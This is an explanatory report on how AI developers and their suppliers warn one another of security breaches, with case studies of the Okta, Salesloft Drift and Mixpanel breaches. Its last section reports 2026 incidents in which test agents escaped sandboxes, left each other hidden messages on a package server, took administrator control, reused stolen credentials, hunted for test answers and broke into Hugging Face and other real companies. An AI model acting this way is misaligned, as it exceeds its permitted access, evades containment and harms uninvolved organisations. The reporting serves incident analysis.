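# How AI Developers Report Security Breaches to One Another

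## What a shared breach is and who can report it to whom

A shared breach is one that reaches several organisations because they rely on the same supplier, credential or system. AI developers run much of their business on other companies' systems, including rented cloud computers, customer-support software and login services. An intruder who breaks into one of these suppliers may be able to reach every developer that depends on it. The harm depends partly on how soon the first company to notice the breach reports it, and to whom.

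Alder, Birch and Cedar are three invented AI developers that compete with one another and buy the same customer-support tool. The tool needs to read each developer's customer records, so the supplier holds a digital key to each of the three databases. An intruder breaks into the supplier's systems and copies all three keys. An engineer at Alder sees somebody downloading records from an unfamiliar network address and cancels the key, which shuts the intruder out of Alder's database within minutes. The keys to Birch's and Cedar's databases still work. Alder does not yet know whether the supplier or one of Alder's own staff lost the key. It can ring the supplier, warn its two rivals, file a report with a government agency, publish what happened, or say nothing until its lawyers have reviewed the incident.

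### Breach, near miss, vulnerability, threat indicator

A breach is unauthorised access to a system or its data, whether by a person or by an AI agent. In the example, the intruder has breached the supplier by copying the keys and Alder by using one of them to read records. Birch is a harder case, because the intruder has its key but has not tried it. NIST's *Privacy Breach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, covers data that an outsider "potentially accesses", which arguably includes Birch already. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) also includes a term for what happened at the supplier, "supply chain compromise", which applies as soon as an adversary can make use of the incident, whether or not they do.

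A near miss is an event that could have become a breach but caused no harm. Suppose Cedar had set its database to accept the key only from the supplier's network addresses. If the intruder tried the key from somewhere else, the database would refuse it, and Cedar would have had a near miss. The European Union (2022), in its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, counts as near misses both events that somebody prevented and events that did not materialise. The general US federal definition of an incident includes an event that "imminently" jeopardises a system, but for the incident-reporting law Congress excluded events that do so ["imminently, but not actually"](U.S. Code).

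Cedar's refused login can therefore count as an incident under the first definition but not the second. Birch's case is still undecided, but it too will have had a near miss if it hears in time to cancel its key.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In the example, the vulnerability might be that the supplier kept its customers' keys in a file any employee could open. The European definition covers flaws in products and services. The American one also includes any process or procedure that could help defeat a security control, so it covers a help desk's practice of resetting passwords for any caller who sounds convincing.

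A threat indicator is a technical trace of an attack that others can search for. Examples in NIST's 2016 guide to sharing threat information include the address of a suspect server, the fingerprint of a malicious file and the subject line of a malicious email. Alder's indicator is the unfamiliar network address. It is the least embarrassing thing Alder could share, since an address and a date show Birch what to look for without revealing how many records Alder lost. The US legal definition is much broader and includes the vulnerability itself and a description of the data taken.

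### How suppliers connect firms that never deal with each other

A cloud is a group of computers that one company owns and many others rent over the internet. The provider runs the software that keeps all its customers' data separate, so a flaw in that software can expose many customers at once. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one company's program accepts from another's, such as "fetch this user's record".

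The keys in the example are access tokens. A token lets one program act in another on a user's behalf without a password, and a copy generally works as well as the original until it expires or someone cancels it. An identity provider is a company whose service logs users in to many other companies' systems. An employee signs in once, and the mail, code repository and payroll systems all rely on the provider to confirm who she is. An intruder who controls the provider's systems may be able to log in to any of these services as her.

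OpenAI and Anthropic share suppliers in this way. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (version of 9 July 2026) covers the companies that handle its customers' data. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Cerebras supply cloud infrastructure, and Okta handles user logins through its Auth0 service. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, captured Anthropic's equivalent list the same month. Six suppliers appear on both lists: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, the web-traffic company Cloudflare, the login company WorkOS and the support-software company Intercom. A breach at any of them could concern both developers, though how badly would depend on what the intruder took. The overlap may be larger, because OpenAI's list leaves out suppliers that don't handle customer data.

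Three of the six shared suppliers, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, also develop AI models, so a developer that reports a problem to its cloud provider may be reporting it to a competitor. Because developers publish these supplier lists, Alder's engineer could probably find out in a few minutes whether Birch uses the same supplier. It is harder for her to know whom to call at Birch and whether she is allowed to.

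### Five routes for a report

The supplier can warn its customers because it has a list of every key and the company it belongs to. Its warning can reach Birch and Cedar the same night, and each can then cancel its key and search its logs for anything the intruder did. But the supplier can do this only if it has noticed the breach, and in the example it has not.

The customer then has to tell the supplier first. Once Alder calls, the supplier can cancel every key at once and start looking for the flaw. But Alder cannot control what the supplier does next. The supplier may doubt that the fault is its own, or spend a week checking before it tells anyone else.

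A direct warning from Alder to Birch avoids that delay. Birch can block the address, search its old logs for it and replace its key, which is what NIST means by allowing "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". The warning also helps Alder, which cannot tell on its own whether the key was leaked by the supplier or by Alder's own staff. If Birch finds the same address in its logs, the supplier is much more likely to be the source. The obstacle is that Alder would have to tell a competitor about its own breach.

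A government agency can reach companies that Alder has never heard of. Under American law, the federal response to an incident includes giving the affected company technical help and searching for others exposed to the same or similar vulnerabilities. The European Union requires each member state to have a computer security incident response team, which sends out early warnings, in near real time if possible, and helps important companies respond. One team in each country also acts as a trusted intermediary for vulnerabilities, which means it contacts the affected companies, negotiates when to publish, and keeps the reporter anonymous on request. Alder could use that service to report the supplier's flaw, but the article that promises anonymity does not extend it to a company reporting its own breach.

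A public notice reaches everyone else, including victims nobody thought to warn and the people whose records the intruder took, who can then change their passwords and watch for fraud. But the intruder can read it too, and if Birch's key still works, a notice on the first night might prompt the intruder to rush to use it.

A neutral intermediary, neither a competitor nor an enforcer, can also receive reports and pass on what others need, either between rivals or between a firm and the state. In some industries, members run such a body, called an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). The US government plans one for AI, but *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that the plan covers infrastructure sectors that use AI and omits the companies that develop it.

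### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief of 12 May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and it depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after a qualifying event, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident and recovering from it, led by the affected company's own teams.

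Alder's engineer was doing incident response when she cancelled the key, and a filing with an agency would be incident reporting. A call to Birch that same night is the kind of warning that matters most in a shared breach, but it fits none of the Forum's categories well. It is closest to response, which allows for other affected parties, but the Forum's account of outside help concentrates on lawyers, forensic consultants, contractors and government agencies. The Forum describes sharing as generally proactive, done in anticipation of future risks and without a triggering event, whereas Alder's call is urgent and has a clear trigger. The call isn't reporting either, because Birch is not an authority.

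The Forum also wants near misses kept mostly out of compulsory reporting. It argues that broad triggers would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. Both arguments are plausible, but Cedar's refused login might have been the earliest sign that somebody had stolen the supplier's keys, and under a voluntary scheme the others would hear of it only if Cedar chose to tell them. The Forum's members are also among the companies that would have to report under such laws, and the Forum asks in its brief that those companies help write the definitions. In slides for a NIST workshop two days later, the Forum noted that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

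### What differs for AI developers

Most of this would also hold for three banks, but a bank can reissue a stolen card number. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that weights now represent billions of dollars of research investment and are priority targets for state intelligence services. A rough warning right away is therefore far more useful to a developer whose weights are still safe than an accurate one a month later.

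There are also very few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. This should make sharing easy, since the security chiefs of the Forum's six members could all join one call. But it makes anonymity difficult, because removing the name from a report hides little when only a handful of companies could have written it. Gekker and colleagues add that the technology changes so fast that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months, which is an argument against any slow channel.

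The intruder may also be an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, observe that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious attacker and a harmed operator. They point to recent cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In such a case the agent's developer may hold the best evidence of what happened, and its report is an admission about its own product.

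Agents may also leave fewer of the usual traces. Gekker and colleagues warn that an agent already at work inside a company's network, with broad permissions, might carry out an attack without contacting whoever directs it, so the victim would have no control server address to pass on. Investigators would instead need a record of what the agent did. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, suggest recording the tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to memory, and how much autonomy it had. They found no security reporting standard for AI agents. Records this detailed can leak private data, and a system that collects them becomes a target for attackers.

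### What the field lacks

Gekker and colleagues based their agenda on interviews and a workshop, where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities. Seven other experts judged how hard each priority would be to carry out. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

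The agenda argues that people already know about the problem but lack the institutions to deal with it. General cybersecurity channels exist, but they weren't designed to take a report of an AI-specific incident from one developer, remove the sensitive details and pass the rest to its competitors. As a result, when one organisation discovers a failure, the others often don't learn of it until it recurs. The agenda credits the Frontier Model Forum with some coordination, but finds gaps in its participation, the depth of its security work and its day-to-day operational sharing.

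They favour a dedicated body, such as an ISAC for AI, that would put speed ahead of completeness and send early warnings while an incident is still under way. Short of that, they propose agreed categories of incident, technical methods for sharing details without exposing trade secrets, and legal work on the antitrust, liability and contract concerns that deter companies from sharing information.

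The panel had only fourteen scorers, and three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, which sells security testing to frontier developers. The paper discloses that several recommendations, including those on simulated attacks, auditing and security standards, match Irregular's services. Information sharing is not among its examples, so that ranking looks less exposed to the conflict of interest than some of the others.

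## Stolen credentials at shared suppliers: Okta, Salesloft Drift and Mixpanel

Between September 2023 and November 2025, intruders broke into three companies that sell business software. Okta logs employees in to their employers' systems, Salesloft runs the Drift chat tool that many firms put on their websites, and Mixpanel measures how visitors use a site. None of them trains frontier AI models, but OpenAI was a Mixpanel customer. Cloudflare, which supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped an intruder in the Okta breach and had support records stolen in the Drift breach. Several victims published dated accounts, so readers can trace, almost day by day, who knew what and whom they told.

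### Okta, autumn 2023

When an Okta customer has a technical problem, a support agent may ask for a HAR file, a recording of what the customer's browser exchanged with a website. The recording can include a session token, which a site gives to a browser after login so that the user doesn't have to sign in on every page. Like an access token, it works for anyone who has a copy. Customers uploaded these files to Okta's support system, which an intruder got into on 28 September 2023.

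The intruder used a service account, a login meant for a program rather than a person. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023), Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, reported that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a company laptop and that the service account's password had been saved to that profile. The most likely explanation was that someone had then broken into the employee's Google account or personal device.

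1Password, which makes a password manager, noticed first. On 29 September it saw suspicious activity in the Okta system that controls its employees' logins and stopped it immediately, as Canahuati reported in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (2023). It told Okta the same day, and Okta opened an investigation but suspected that 1Password had fallen for a phishing message or had malware on one of its machines. The two companies met on four consecutive days without determining the cause. Okta's suspicion was reasonable on the first day, because a single customer with a hijacked session looks to a supplier much like a customer with an infected laptop.

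The second report was harder to explain that way. On 2 October an administrator at the security company BeyondTrust uploaded a HAR file at the request of an Okta support agent. Within 30 minutes someone at an IP address in Malaysia was using the administrator's session. BeyondTrust's access rules kept the intruder out of the main control panel, but the session still worked through Okta's API, which those rules did not cover. The intruder used the API to create an account named to look like a backup service. BeyondTrust disabled the account before anyone could use it and contacted Okta that day (BeyondTrust, 2023).

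BeyondTrust quickly ruled out its own systems. The administrator logged in with a method that resists phishing, and a search of the systems connected to the account found no sign of an intruder. The search also found the HAR file, which the administrator had made only at Okta's request. By 3 October BeyondTrust had concluded that the leak was probably inside Okta's support organisation. It asked the support staff to tell Okta's security team, since other customers might also be exposed. It made the same case in calls with Okta's security staff on 11 and 13 October, and noted each time that Okta had not told it of any known breach.

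A third customer reported suspicious activity on 12 October. Okta had been investigating throughout, but it missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days, according to Bradbury, because its investigators started from the support cases and looked at the logs linked to them. The intruder had gone straight to the list of files, and the system recorded that as a different type of event from opening a file within a support case.

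On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta a threat indicator, a network address from the attack of 2 October. Okta searched its support logs for the address, found the service account on 16 October and disabled it the next day. The address had been in BeyondTrust's logs for eleven days. Neither company has explained why it was not shared sooner, but BeyondTrust spent the first nine of those days trying to reach someone beyond Okta's support desk.

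Okta then copied the files it knew the intruder had opened, counted 134 customers among their owners, and cancelled the session tokens inside, but it had missed some files. On 18 October Cloudflare discovered an intruder in its own Okta system, who had used a token from a Cloudflare employee's support ticket and taken over two employee accounts. Cloudflare contacted Okta. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) write in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that Cloudflare had detected the attack more than 24 hours before Okta warned it. Also on 18 October, Okta found that its log search had left out the intruder's final hours in the support system. The complete logs led it to more stolen files, and on 19 October it identified Cloudflare as the fifth and last customer whose sessions the intruder had hijacked.

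On 19 October, twenty days after 1Password's report, Okta also wrote to every customer with a registered security contact to say whether the breach had affected them. It published a notice the next day. 1Password could not confirm where its intruder had come from until late on 20 October.

In their post about the breach, Cloudflare's engineers urged Okta to take any report of compromise seriously and act on it at once. Cloudflare and BeyondTrust both promoted their own security products in their posts, so they had some reason to make their detection look fast and Okta's slow. But Okta's timeline gives the same dates for the warnings. The delay also did clear harm, since the attack on Cloudflare came 15 days after BeyondTrust had told Okta that other customers might be in danger.

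### Okta's revised count

On 20 October, in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023), Bradbury wrote that Okta had already notified all affected customers, and that those who had heard nothing could assume their Okta environments and support tickets were untouched. Two weeks later, Okta put the total at 134 customers, fewer than one percent of its customers.

Okta revised its account on 29 November. KrebsOnSecurity (2023), a security news site, reported that day that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all users of the support system at Okta, which had more than 18,000 customers. The exceptions were customers in two high-security government environments, who had a separate support system, and users of the separate support system for Auth0, the Okta login service on OpenAI's supplier list.

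The count of 134 customers did not change, because it referred to files and the new finding concerned a contact list. For 99.6 percent of the people on the list, the only contact details were a name and an email address. Stolen names and email addresses are much less dangerous than a stolen session token, but many of the people administered their companies' login systems, which made them good targets for phishing messages that appeared to come from Okta.

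Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* also explained the mistake. The intruder had run a standard report on the first day, 28 September. When Okta's staff ran the same report to see what it contained, they left its usual filters on and got a short file. In November somebody noticed that the download log showed a larger file. With the filters removed, the report was close to the logged size and listed every user. Most of Okta's customers had relied for forty days on a reassurance based on the incorrectly reproduced report.

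Cloudflare, by contrast, knew that the intruder had obtained some of its credentials and meant to replace them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admitted in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it missed four out of thousands, one token and three service accounts, because staff wrongly believed that nobody used them. The intruder began trying them on 14 November, got into Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug tracker and source code, and read tickets about the company's response to the Okta breach. An automated alert detected the intruder on 23 November, and Cloudflare had shut off all access by the next day.

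Cloudflare treated 76 source code repositories as stolen, although it could not confirm that they had left its systems. It then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 machines. It believes the attacker worked for a state and wanted lasting access to its global network. Cloudflare published the attacker's network addresses so other victims of the Okta breach could search their logs for them.

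### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that chats with visitors on a company's website and passes the information it collects to the sales team. To do that, it has to connect to the company's customer records, which many firms keep in Salesforce, a cloud service for sales and support. An administrator approves the connection once. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token and a refresh token that Drift can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Drift held such tokens for hundreds of companies, and some of the tokens gave access to other services, such as Google's email.

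An intruder had access to the account of Salesloft, Drift's owner, on GitHub, a code-storage service, for months before anyone lost data. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that the access lasted from March to June 2025. The intruder then moved into Drift's Amazon cloud account and took the customers' tokens, SecurityWeek reported. By early September, nobody had worked out how the intruder got into the GitHub account, according to The Hacker News (2025).

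The intruder stole data from customers from about 8 to 18 August, using stolen tokens to log in to their Salesforce records as if it were Drift. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes the method. The intruder counted the accounts, users and support cases, exported them in bulk, and then searched the data for passwords and for keys to cloud services such as Amazon's, which people often paste into support tickets. The analysts concluded that the intruder was mainly after these credentials, which it could use for further breaches.

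Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by a victim. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records on the evening of 12 August, spent some hours on 13 and 14 August learning how they were organised, and stayed away for nearly two days. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare later reconstructed the sequence from other logs, but it began responding only after someone else told it there was a problem.

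On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. Because the two companies could do this centrally, they locked the intruder out of every customer's Salesforce records, including those of customers who did not know they were at risk. IT Brew (2025) reported that a notice on Drift's website mentioned a security issue and asked administrators to reconnect. Cloudflare saw no reason to connect the notice with its own data until Salesforce and Salesloft told it of the link on 23 August, six days after the theft. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, also learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected Drift and began checking which of its suppliers used the tool. It confirmed that it was a victim after Salesloft published more detail on 26 August.

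### Tracing the thefts to Drift

Tracing the cause took several companies. Salesforce and Salesloft had linked the thefts to Drift by 20 August. Google's analysts then attributed the campaign to a single intruder, and on 26 August they published 20 network addresses and four software signatures that companies could search for in their own records. Salesloft hired Mandiant on 28 August, and the GitHub finding followed in early September. Salesforce published nothing about Drift in its *Security Advisories* until 27 August, a week after the tokens stopped working.

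The first public description of the breach was too narrow. Salesloft had indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe, and Google's analysts repeated this on 26 August. Two days later they found that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google cancelled those tokens, eight days after the Salesforce tokens had been cancelled, and began notifying the account administrators. Larsen and colleagues advised every Drift customer to assume that any token connected to Drift had been stolen.

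Nobody had notified the search-software company Elastic that it was a victim, but it knew that it used Drift, so it investigated after the public disclosure. It found that the intruder might have been able to read one employee's inbox. A few of the emails contained what looked like working credentials, so Elastic warned the customers who had sent them. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift attacks hit Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler* reported that SpyCloud, a security firm, lost data from its Salesforce records even though it had stopped using Salesloft and Drift. Presumably the connection was still active after the contract ended. If so, a supplier that warned only its current customers would have missed SpyCloud.

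This time Okta was a target, and it had a near miss like the one imagined earlier for Cedar. The intruder tried to reach Okta's Salesforce records with a stolen Drift token, but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how staff heard of the Drift breach, searched the logs, found the attempts and matched them to addresses that Google had published. The failed logins could have warned Drift's other customers early, but blocked connections seem to have been too ordinary for anyone at Okta to investigate before news of the breach.

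Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be victims. By early September, about three percent of them (22) had said publicly that they were affected. They included Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, PagerDuty and Tenable, and most, like Cloudflare, sell security or technical services to other businesses. Some of the others may have told their customers privately, and some Drift customers that CyberScoop contacted had found no theft, so a lack of public statements does not show that the rest hid anything.

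Victims also had to warn their own customers. Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its own service in the stolen tickets and replaced them all, though it found no sign of misuse. Only customers could change the passwords to other companies' systems that they had pasted into tickets. Cloudflare notified its customers on 2 September, ten days after it learned of the breach and 16 days after the theft. It spent much of that time working out whose data was in the tickets. An AI developer that did not use Drift could still have been at risk if it had once put a password in a Cloudflare support ticket. Cloudflare did not name the affected customers.

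A similar theft followed within three months at Gainsight, which makes customer relationship management software. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same security controls with protecting Okta both times.

### Mixpanel, November 2025

The Mixpanel breach directly affected a frontier developer, OpenAI, which used Mixpanel to measure how people used the website where programmers manage their access to its models. Mixpanel detected a smishing campaign (phishing by text message) on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. According to OpenAI, Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported a set of customer data. The first date may refer to the text messages and the second to the discovery of the theft.

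Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI has not said when. On 25 November Mixpanel gave OpenAI the stolen dataset, and OpenAI published a notice the next day, while it was still writing to the affected people and organisations. The dataset had taken 16 days to reach OpenAI, which did not explain why. After Mixpanel's first message, OpenAI could have told users that something had happened at a supplier, but not whether their own details were involved. A warning to everyone would have alarmed many people who were not affected.

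The attacker may have obtained users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists chats, requests to the models, passwords, API keys and payment details among the information that was not in the data. OpenAI saw no need for users to reset their passwords, but it warned them about phishing. The warning was justified, because a message containing a programmer's name and the correct organisation ID looks genuine, and many of these users hold API keys that let their employers' software use OpenAI's models.

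On 19 December OpenAI corrected its account of who was affected. The original notice had mentioned only API users, but the data also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had filed help requests or logged in to its developer site. OpenAI said it had notified these people along with the others. By then it had stopped using Mixpanel and begun reviewing the security of its other suppliers.

Mixpanel said it had contacted every customer involved, and that any customer it had not contacted was unaffected. OpenAI could check this only for itself. The theft took place entirely inside Mixpanel's systems, so another AI developer that used Mixpanel would have found no suspicious login in its own logs and would have had to rely on Mixpanel to tell it whether it was affected.

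### Who can list the victims

1Password and BeyondTrust, like Alder, could each see only the attack on itself. Only Okta had the records to identify the other victims, but three customers alerted Okta before it found anything. Similarly, the US State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email before Microsoft did.

Other companies can sometimes identify some of the victims, because a token connects two systems and both keep records of it. Salesforce could see which of its customers had connected Drift, and Google, which did not use Drift, could identify the email accounts that the intruder had opened. But neither had the other's records, and only Salesloft knew every service that its customers had connected. A victim's first warning may come from whichever of these companies checks its records first.

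Even the supplier's list of affected customers can be wrong. Okta's was wrong because of a filter, and Salesloft's because it left out the email connection. Both Okta and Mixpanel encouraged customers to assume they were unaffected if they heard nothing. This is convenient for a supplier, which then has to write only to the victims it knows about, but it gives the customers it missed a reason to stop looking. Elastic found its exposed inbox because it did not wait for a notice.

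Published threat indicators partly make up for the missing list. A company can search its logs for a published address without being on anyone's list or telling anyone what it finds. Customers can also send indicators to a supplier, as BeyondTrust did. But indicators are useless to a customer whose data was stolen from the supplier's own computers. In the Drift case, Google published the addresses eight days after the last known theft, too late to prevent the losses but in time to help victims discover what had been taken.

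Okta is promoting a common standard that would let software companies automate part of this. An application could alert all the others connected to it, in real time, that an account was no longer safe, and could cancel a stolen token everywhere at once. That might have closed Drift's email connection on 20 August instead of 28 August. Okta sells login services and would benefit if the standard were widely adopted. The standard would have done little for Okta's own customers in 2023, because someone has to know about a breach to send an alert, and for more than two weeks Okta did not believe it had been breached.

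Legal duties to notify customers, such as the one that US banking rules place on some suppliers, can take effect too late if they begin only when the supplier concludes that it has had an incident, because customers can reach that conclusion earlier. BeyondTrust worked out on 3 October that the breach was at Okta, which 1Password could confirm only on 20 October. The two companies had stopped intruders in their Okta systems within four days of each other, but BeyondTrust's timeline includes no contact with 1Password. If they had shared their findings, Okta would have found it harder to keep blaming malware at one customer. A neutral intermediary with both reports could have advised all of Okta's customers that week to stop uploading browser recordings, without waiting for Okta to accept fault. It would still have needed Okta's logs to find out whose recordings the intruder had already taken.

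## The 2026 test breaches: OpenAI, Hugging Face and a shared testing vendor

In the summer of 2026, AI developers had to report break-ins that their own models had committed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, during one of OpenAI's own tests. Separately, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real companies' systems during tests set up by Irregular, the security-testing firm whose employees had helped write the agenda calling for faster warnings between developers. News of the first episode led to the discovery of the second.

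### Hugging Face and OpenAI compare evidence

The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way online and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's post-mortem, which traces the agents' activity from 9 to 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on Saturday 11 July and that Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July. By then they had collected keys to several internal systems and copied four private code repositories.

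Hugging Face told the public three days later, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and said the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, advised users to replace their access tokens, and promised to contact anyone affected. It also said that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. The post contained no threat indicators for other companies to use.

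OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's later technical report describes what followed. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to the test and began shutting it down that evening, but saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they searched files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service and found Hugging Face credentials there. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials.

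Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own breach. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. By comparing findings, the companies established within a day that they had been investigating two ends of the same intrusion, which neither had worked out alone.

The exchange of 17 July looks like a missed chance. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by then and mentioned it, OpenAI could have recognised its own machine. The two extra days would have mattered. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model picked up keys left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to a server in OpenAI's research systems. But Hugging Face had reason to be careful about what it revealed, because it did not know who had attacked it and, as far as it knew, OpenAI was another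 worried customer.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach, one day after it connected them to the incident and eight days after Hugging Face stopped the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the same day that he saw no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

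### What OpenAI had noticed before July

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages on a server meant only to supply software packages, and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. The staff on call linked the alert to the test and advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the package server crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it, and they shut it down.

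The following day OpenAI reported the vulnerability behind this to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board was or why it mattered.

OpenAI reported the software flaw in a day because software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws. The agents' behaviour was at least as important, but nobody had a routine for reporting it, even inside OpenAI. That behaviour had already affected Hugging Face on 26 May, when agents used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally left exposed online and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. But if someone had noticed the May activity at the time and told Hugging Face,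 the company would have known more than six weeks before the intrusion that someone's agents were using its users' tokens.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It is also writing a procedure for handling misbehaving models. The procedure specifies who decides whether to pause a test and who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves OpenAI to decide when to notify them.

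### The other companies in OpenAI's investigation

The two companies then investigated together, and OpenAI contributed to the post-mortem that Hugging Face published in late July. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Five days later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with the short update OpenAI had added to its statement.

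The update also reported that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly. Agents in other tests had entered a few more accounts. In its technical report, OpenAI names one company whose service the agents had used, the cloud provider Modal, where they had taken over a customer's application. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact. OpenAI calls the company that hosted the storage account only "Organization 1", so that company's other customers cannot tell from the report that agents used its service as a staging post. They may not need to know, since OpenAI found no sign that the agents had got beyond one user's account.

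### Anthropic checks its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar cases two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that same day, when it found records in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six involved the same company.

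All six runs took place in or around test environments from Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. One victim had the same name as the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack. Another was a security firm whose scanner automatically installed a malicious software package that Claude had published. Claude found the third victim by scanning about 9,000 targets.

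On 27 July Anthropic informed Irregular and tried to contact the three companies. It reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Without the review, they might never have learned of it. They were worse off than the customers in the Drift breach, who could at least read about a tool they knew they used. These companies had no dealings with Irregular and no reason to suspect that an AI test concerned them.

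Anthropic said in a September follow-up that its first search had missed some runs with internet access. It had relied on an AI agent to search the records because it wanted to disclose quickly. It found the missed runs in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, also in an Irregular environment. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, going well beyond cybersecurity tests. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

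In September, Anthropic corrected its explanation of the incidents as well as its count. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because Claude had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July. The early report was still useful because it let the two companies start repairs in July.

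### From Irregular to the other developers

Irregular told OpenAI about a second breach on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 4 August and stressed that this breach was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. In the Irregular test, the fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. OpenAI's public admission on 21 July had thus led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to a private warning eight days later.

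Meta followed on 5 August. It said it had learned of its incident from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective when it had the facts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, by Pardesi and Dey, reported that Irregular told Reuters Meta's case was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed.

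Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal asked about the matter and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular confirmed that all the breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

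| Developer and episode | How and when it learned | First public statement | Notice to the companies entered |
|---|---|---|---|
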